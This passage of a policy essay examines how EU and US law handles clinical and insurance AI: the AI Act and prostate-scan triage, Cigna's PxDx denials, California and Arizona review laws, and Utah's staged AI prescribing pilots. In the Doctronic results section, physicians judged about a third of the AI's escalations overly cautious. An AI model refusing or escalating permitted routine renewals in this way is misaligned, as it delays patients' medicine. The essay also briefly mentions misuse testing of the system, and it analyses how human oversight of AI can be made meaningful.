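The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system to be competent.

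### A missed prostate cancer

In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) worked out how the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation would apply to software that sorts prostate scans. If the software is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist looks at the scan. Radiologists read the rest. The researchers cite an estimate that this could reduce radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

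Suppose the software clears a man's scan, and 14 months later a biopsy finds a significant cancer that was visible on that scan. The urologist or pathologist would probably notice the discrepancy first and should tell the radiology department. The department would then keep the scan and the software's output as evidence, record the harm to the patient and inform the manufacturer. It should not try to fix the software itself while the manufacturer investigates.

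Under device law, the manufacturer would have at most 15 days to report the missed cancer to the national authority for medical devices, or 10 if the patient had died or his health had unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. After investigating, it must send the authority a final report and, if necessary, correct the software and warn hospitals. If the software missed cancers only with one scanner setting, for example, hospitals might have to send those scans back to radiologists until an update was ready.

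Article 73(10) of the AI Act, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, limits reports about medical devices under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, with harm to health reported under device law alone. The missed cancer would therefore normally lead to one report, from the manufacturer. A second might be due under the AI Act if, for instance, the software had discriminated unlawfully by missing more cancers in one ethnic group. Shojaei and colleagues, however, describe the AI Act's deadlines as if they applied alongside those in device law.

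The Medical Device Regulation does not require individual doctors to report suspected serious incidents to the authorities. It only requires governments to encourage professionals and patients to report them, though some countries' own laws go further.

Device law is better than the AI Act at catching problems early. Manufacturers must report incidents that might have led to serious harm, as well as significant increases in less serious incidents. The second requirement matters for the prostate software because any system that clears scans will miss some cancers, so a single miss does not prove that it is faulty. A rising number of misses would be stronger evidence, but the manufacturer can only see the rise if hospitals send it their results.

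The AI Act also requires logs, which could show what the software did with this man's scan and which version was running. But the hospital only has to keep them for six months, and his cancer was discovered after 14 months. Medical-records law may require the hospital to keep the scan for longer, but not necessarily the software's confidence score. A hospital would be wise to keep the logs for years if the tool detects slow-growing cancers.

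The AI Act also requires human oversight, which the Medical Device Regulation does not specifically require. The Commission may limit some of the Act's duties, including the oversight duty in Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Limiting the oversight duty for medical devices would be hard to justify, since device law has no equivalent. The Commission cannot limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 in this way.

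It is still unclear what overseeing the prostate software would involve. Shojaei and colleagues point out that oversight could mean checking each output or checking that the system as a whole works properly. The software would save radiologists no work if they had to read every scan it cleared. The researchers suggest that radiologists could read a random sample, while scanner operators report poor images and urologists report cancers that turn up later. They also want regulators to specify the minimum that overseers must do, because Article 14 does not.

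### Insurance refusals in California and Arizona

The AI Act's list covers the pricing of health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's decision to refuse a particular treatment. Such refusals have been a major concern for American lawmakers, partly because of a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

The investigation concerned PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it. It passed the mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A refusal could leave the patient with the bill, but Cigna replied that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment,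 and that the system sped up payment for routine claims.

Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each refusal take 100 hours to issue 300,000 of them. At five minutes each, the same refusals would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. An insurer that had to review claims properly might decide that many of the cheaper ones were not worth contesting.

A doctor had approved every one of these refusals. California already required a qualified professional to make such decisions when patients sought authorisation for care, so the state's newer law, SB 1120, had to do more than require a doctor's involvement. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation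 and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and it must be open to inspection by the state.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or a request for authorisation before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

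Both laws are broad enough to cover simple software like PxDx, which Cigna said was not AI. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Although its list includes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging of incomes.

The American laws require review only when the insurer wants to refuse. This is a sensible use of doctors' time, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does not leave a patient untreated. If software recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 requests, a doctor has to review only those 100. They may also contain a higher share of mistakes than the 1,000 requests as a whole, which would make the mistakes easier to catch. But neither law changes the fact that the reviewer works for the company that saves money when she refuses.

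Many patients get no protection from either law. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

### How a regulator could check the review

The word "individually" rules out refusing claims in batches, but Arizona's ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is easier to satisfy. A director who glances at the patient's file and then accepts the software's answer has arguably not relied solely on the software. Ben Green found the same weakness in government policies that restrict solely automated decisions.

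A regulator could start with the insurer's computer records. These would show whether the reviewer opened the patient's file, how long it was open and how many cases she decided that day. They would expose a 1.2-second review, but not one in which the reviewer left the file open for five minutes without reading it.

Successful appeals are evidence of wrong refusals, but they give little idea of how common those are. Suppose patients appeal against five of 100 refusals and win four. The number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from four to 99, because nobody has re-examined the 95 that patients accepted.

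A better test of the quality of the decisions would be to give independent clinicians a random sample of cases without telling them what the software or the insurer's reviewer had decided. If they would have approved 20 of 100 refused treatments, the regulator would have a rough estimate of the error rate. It could then compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions to see how many mistakes the reviewer had corrected. This would cost money, and clinicians would disagree about some cases.

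### Presence and the conditions for judgment

A law can require a person to be present for a decision, or it can require that the person have what they need to judge well, such as information, time, training and authority. The three laws combine these requirements differently.

| Law | Who must be involved | Must a person decide each case? | Conditions for judgment | Minimum time or maximum caseload |
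|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People chosen by the organisation using the system | No | Competence, training, authority, support and a system they can understand and override | None |
| California, SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Yes, before care is denied, delayed or changed on grounds of medical necessity | Relevant expertise and consideration of the patient's own circumstances | None |
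| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Yes, before a denial on grounds of medical necessity | Independent medical judgment | None |

A rule that a professional must be present is easy to enforce, because a missing signature is obvious. It also lets patients find out who made a decision. But Cigna's doctors were present, and the experiments on wrong advice showed that even attentive doctors miss errors. Such a rule can also keep a useful tool out of places that have no suitable professional. A state that wants AI to act without a clinician's prior approval may have to waive some of its licensing rules, as Utah has done.

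The AI Act comes closest to requiring the right conditions for human oversight, although the people assigned to oversee an AI system need not be doctors. Hospitals must give these people "necessary support", which could mean a protected hour for each clinic or just a phone number for the IT department. Until a regulator or court defines the term, a hospital can claim to comply while giving its staff far too little time.

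Lawmakers could require organisations to report how many cases each reviewer handles and what share of known errors the reviewer catches. This would be better than a legal minimum time per case, since three minutes, for example, would be too long for an obvious case and too short for a complicated one. An organisation whose reviewers caught very few of the known errors would have to improve the conditions for review or stop counting it as a safeguard. None of the three laws requires this.

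### Who pays when the decision is wrong

The AI Act does not settle who compensates an injured patient. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make compensation claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Liability therefore depends largely on national law, as *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) explains. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, but only applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026.

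In a typical negligence case, a court asks whether the doctor did what a reasonable doctor would have done. If she follows a wrong AI output that a competent colleague would have questioned, she may be liable. The hospital may share liability if it trained her badly or ignored earlier faults, and the manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. As in the thyroid example, she is more exposed to liability if she overrides a correct output, because the record shows that she rejected a correct warning. If she overrides a wrong output, the patient avoids harm and nobody sues, but she may get no credit.

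A simple model shows how this could affect her choice. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *F* the expected legal cost to her of following a wrong output, and *O* the expected legal cost of overriding a right one. Following the AI costs her *pF* on average, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*O*. If she considers only her own legal risk, she will override when:

*p* > *O*/(*O* + *F*)

If a clinician faces the same legal cost for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she overrides whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. That is also best for the patient if both mistakes would do equal harm. If a mistaken override costs her three times as much, she needs to be 75% sure that the AI is wrong before she overrides it, so at 60% she would follow it against her own judgment.

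The American Medical Association has proposed protecting doctors from liability when they reject AI advice. If that protection were complete, a doctor would have a legal reason to override the AI at the slightest doubt, which would be bad for patients. Lawmakers would do better to apply the same test to wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it, by asking whether the doctor's decision was reasonable given what she knew.

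A doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation, such as a much higher dose than the guidelines suggest, takes more legal risk than one who sticks to normal practice. But as more doctors use AI, following it may become normal practice, which would make overriding it harder to defend. Few courts have ruled on such cases, so doctors have to guess how a court would treat them.

Uncertainty about the law may also discourage a doctor from reporting that she signed an incorrect AI output, because a patient could use the report against her. Popa and colleagues surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff in one Romanian hospital and university network in 2026. About a quarter were familiar with the AI Act, and respondents correctly answered an average of 11.6 of 20 questions about liability for AI errors. Those who knew more tended to feel more confident about disclosing and reporting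 an error (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs).

The survey cannot show that knowledge caused the confidence, and it measured what people said they could do rather than how many errors they reported. A doctor who is confident about the procedure still faces the legal risk, and one who understands the law well may have more reason to keep quiet. Her hospital faces a similar risk, because a patient could use a report to prove that the hospital knew about a fault and kept using the system. Article 26 will make it harder for hospitals to ignore serious incidents they have identified, but it does not legally protect the doctor who tells them.

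## Utah's pilots: reducing physician review in stages

Utah lets companies prescribe with AI in pilot programs. Physicians check every case at first, and the state reduces the checking if the results are good enough. The first pilot renews existing prescriptions, and one that began in October 2026 treats acne.

### How Utah waives its licensing rules

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the profession also has to sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pilot lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time, or end it at any time. The aim is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

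The first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite the word "draft", the text that both sides signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises in it not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, though patients can still sue.

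Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The division promises not to discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Once physicians review only a sample of cases, the named prescriber may be a doctor who never saw the case and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for being named.

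Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law also does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### What Doctronic's system may renew

The system can renew a prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of renewable drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excluded controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

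Patients first prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The system checks these details against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else they take, and whether they have had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or the recommended blood tests. If a patient's answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it must refer the patient to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and patients must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

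Doctronic's application relied on a study that its two founders had co-written about 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. But the study was weak evidence about renewals, because treating a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

### The stages in the agreement

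The signed agreement reduces review in three steps:

- for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every AI decision before the pharmacy receives the renewal;
- for the next 1,000 patients, the AI issues renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards;
- after that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total and requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000, but press accounts differ. In January, Becker's reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same count, followed immediately by random sampling of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second stage as a 10% sample.

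The state has since changed the first of these numbers. Each group of medicines now leaves the first stage separately, once physicians have checked 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. The office's FAQ lists no change to the second stage. Doctronic's drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs leave the first stage.

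The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no targets for them. The state was stricter with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* lists Legion's targets as over 98% agreement for the first 250 requests and over 99% for the next 1,000. Without such a target, officials have to decide how much agreement is enough after seeing the results.

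### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds to be appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

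Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases, so readers cannot work out how precise these percentages are. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

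State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is sensible, and it suggests that many of the reviewers' disagreements with the AI were matters of opinion. It does not establish that the renewals were right, because the reviewers and the AI could make the same mistake.

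One reason they might is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician didn't know about it either and could reasonably approve a dangerous renewal. Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation they have already seen, as the experiments with wrong advice showed.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals instead of escalating them. Some tuning would help patients, since a needless referral can delay their medicine, but it would also change the system that physicians checked. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, who warns that vendors may make significant changes after adoption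 without facing the same scrutiny again. If Doctronic loosens its rules for a group of drugs, physicians should go back to checking those renewals before they are issued. TechTarget reports that the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says it is not rushing to reduce it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had also given an update about three months after launch, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and its physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, which they planned to measure mostly in later stages.

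### The licensing board's demand for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that every renewal needs clinical judgment, because a doctor may have to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without such checks, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

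Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board, an advisory body, should have made its recommendation at a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

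The reply is persuasive about the first stage, but the board's objection is stronger for the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the office in May that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Another drawback is that patients may see doctors less. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems.

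The board's letter describes how doctors should renew prescriptions, but most may not do it that way. The office argues that covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, though it concedes that national data on this are limited. Independent reviewers could settle part of the dispute by judging a sample of clinicians' renewals alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which.

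The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months into the partnership, and does not report a later stage. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026. The office says that continuing the pilot after that requires a new decision, and it has not announced one in its FAQ.

### Renewing a prescription without the medical record

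A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not why his doctor chose them or what his blood tests found. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes and his kidneys have weakened since his last prescription, which can make the drug unsafe. The test result is in his doctor's files, but he may not know about it, and Surescripts would show only that he collects his tablets on time.

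In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered three options:

- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or give him a free video visit, before the AI renews anything;
- recommend the record or the visit, let patients decline, and record their reasons;
- leave the pilot unchanged.

They chose the second option. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Officials also pointed out that telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without a patient's earlier records, and that Utah already lets pharmacists dispense some emergency refills without contacting the prescriber.

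The memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine him. Past results are also most important in chronic disease, because the question is usually whether something has changed.

Its weakest argument is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record would matter most. But the same memorandum proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. All four were on the list, as was metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. A more consistent rule would require a record or recent test for every such drug and leave it optional for hay fever tablets.

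Officials also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides include clearer liability terms and better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches, from the pilot's drug list.

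### The Nolla acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write patients' first prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It must not treat some patients, including those who have severe acne, are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports.

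Choosing a new treatment requires more judgment than renewing an old one, but these drugs are less dangerous than many on Doctronic's list. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Renews existing prescriptions | Assesses acne and prescribes creams and gels |
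| Review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

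A "hard stop" is a fixed rule that prevents the AI from prescribing, for example to someone who is pregnant. Counting these separately makes sense because an agreement rate gives a disagreement over two similar creams the same weight as a dangerous mistake. But a hard stop for pregnancy works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and tells the app.

The definition of agreement can determine whether a system passes. Doctronic's 97% would meet Nolla's 95% threshold, but its 91% would not, and neither would meet Legion's. A system can also pass by chance when the sample is small. If physicians would agree with an AI 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases.

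Nolla's pilot has more independent review than Doctronic's had at first. Two independent physicians check each early prescription. Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and as a result the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. She has less reason than an employee to overlook the company's mistakes, although she could still miss something the app never asked about. Nolla has to report adverse events within 24 hours. Under the office's rules for such pilots, after a severe event physicians must again review every case before a prescription is issued.

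The pilot can also measure results that matter to patients. Patients check in every week, and those who are not improving move to a clinician, Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Acne is visible in a photograph, so independent doctors could compare patients' skin before and after treatment. That comparison would be more informative than Nolla's own tests, which found agreement of over 96%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

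### What a clean record can show

Small tests can miss rare, serious errors, as the comparisons between AI and doctors showed. If physicians have reviewed a given number of cases and found no serious error, a short calculation shows how high the rate of serious errors could still be.

If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

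(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. A clean run of 100 cases, the size of Nolla's first stage, gives an upper bound of 3%. For 250 cases the bound is 1.2%, and for all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages it would be 0.24%.

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error. Whether a state should wait that long depends on how often ordinary renewals go wrong and how many patients run out of medicine in the meantime.

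The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share *c* of these errors, the bound becomes 3/(*cn*). With a catch rate of 40%, 250 cases with no serious errors found give a bound of 3%, the same as 100 cases with perfect reviewers.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of later ones. Many of Doctronic's patients return to renew a second or third drug, and if the AI has no record of one patient's kidney problem, it could get all of that patient's renewals wrong. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners and all 10 were safe, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) Counting 250 prescriptions within each group, as the state now does, lowers that limit to 1.2% if all 250 are safe.

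### What later sampling could miss

Monthly samples are good at finding common problems but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects five patients in a month, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about 23%. The review may also come too late, because a patient with a 30-day supply could have taken most of it by then.

Reviewing a larger sample would not reveal harm that leaves no trace in the AI's conversation with the patient. If someone on a blood thinner bleeds and goes to an emergency department, the record of the renewal may still look reasonable. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it learns of, but the agreement does not require the emergency doctor to tell Doctronic. The agreement provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes, so a dangerous fault could remain in place for months before a review found it.

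The state could make the sample more useful by drawing more cases from the riskier drugs and following those patients through hospital and laboratory records. For some of them, an independent physician could take the patient's history herself and read the full medical record before seeing the AI's decision. This would take much longer than approving a finished summary, but it could reveal questions the AI should have asked.
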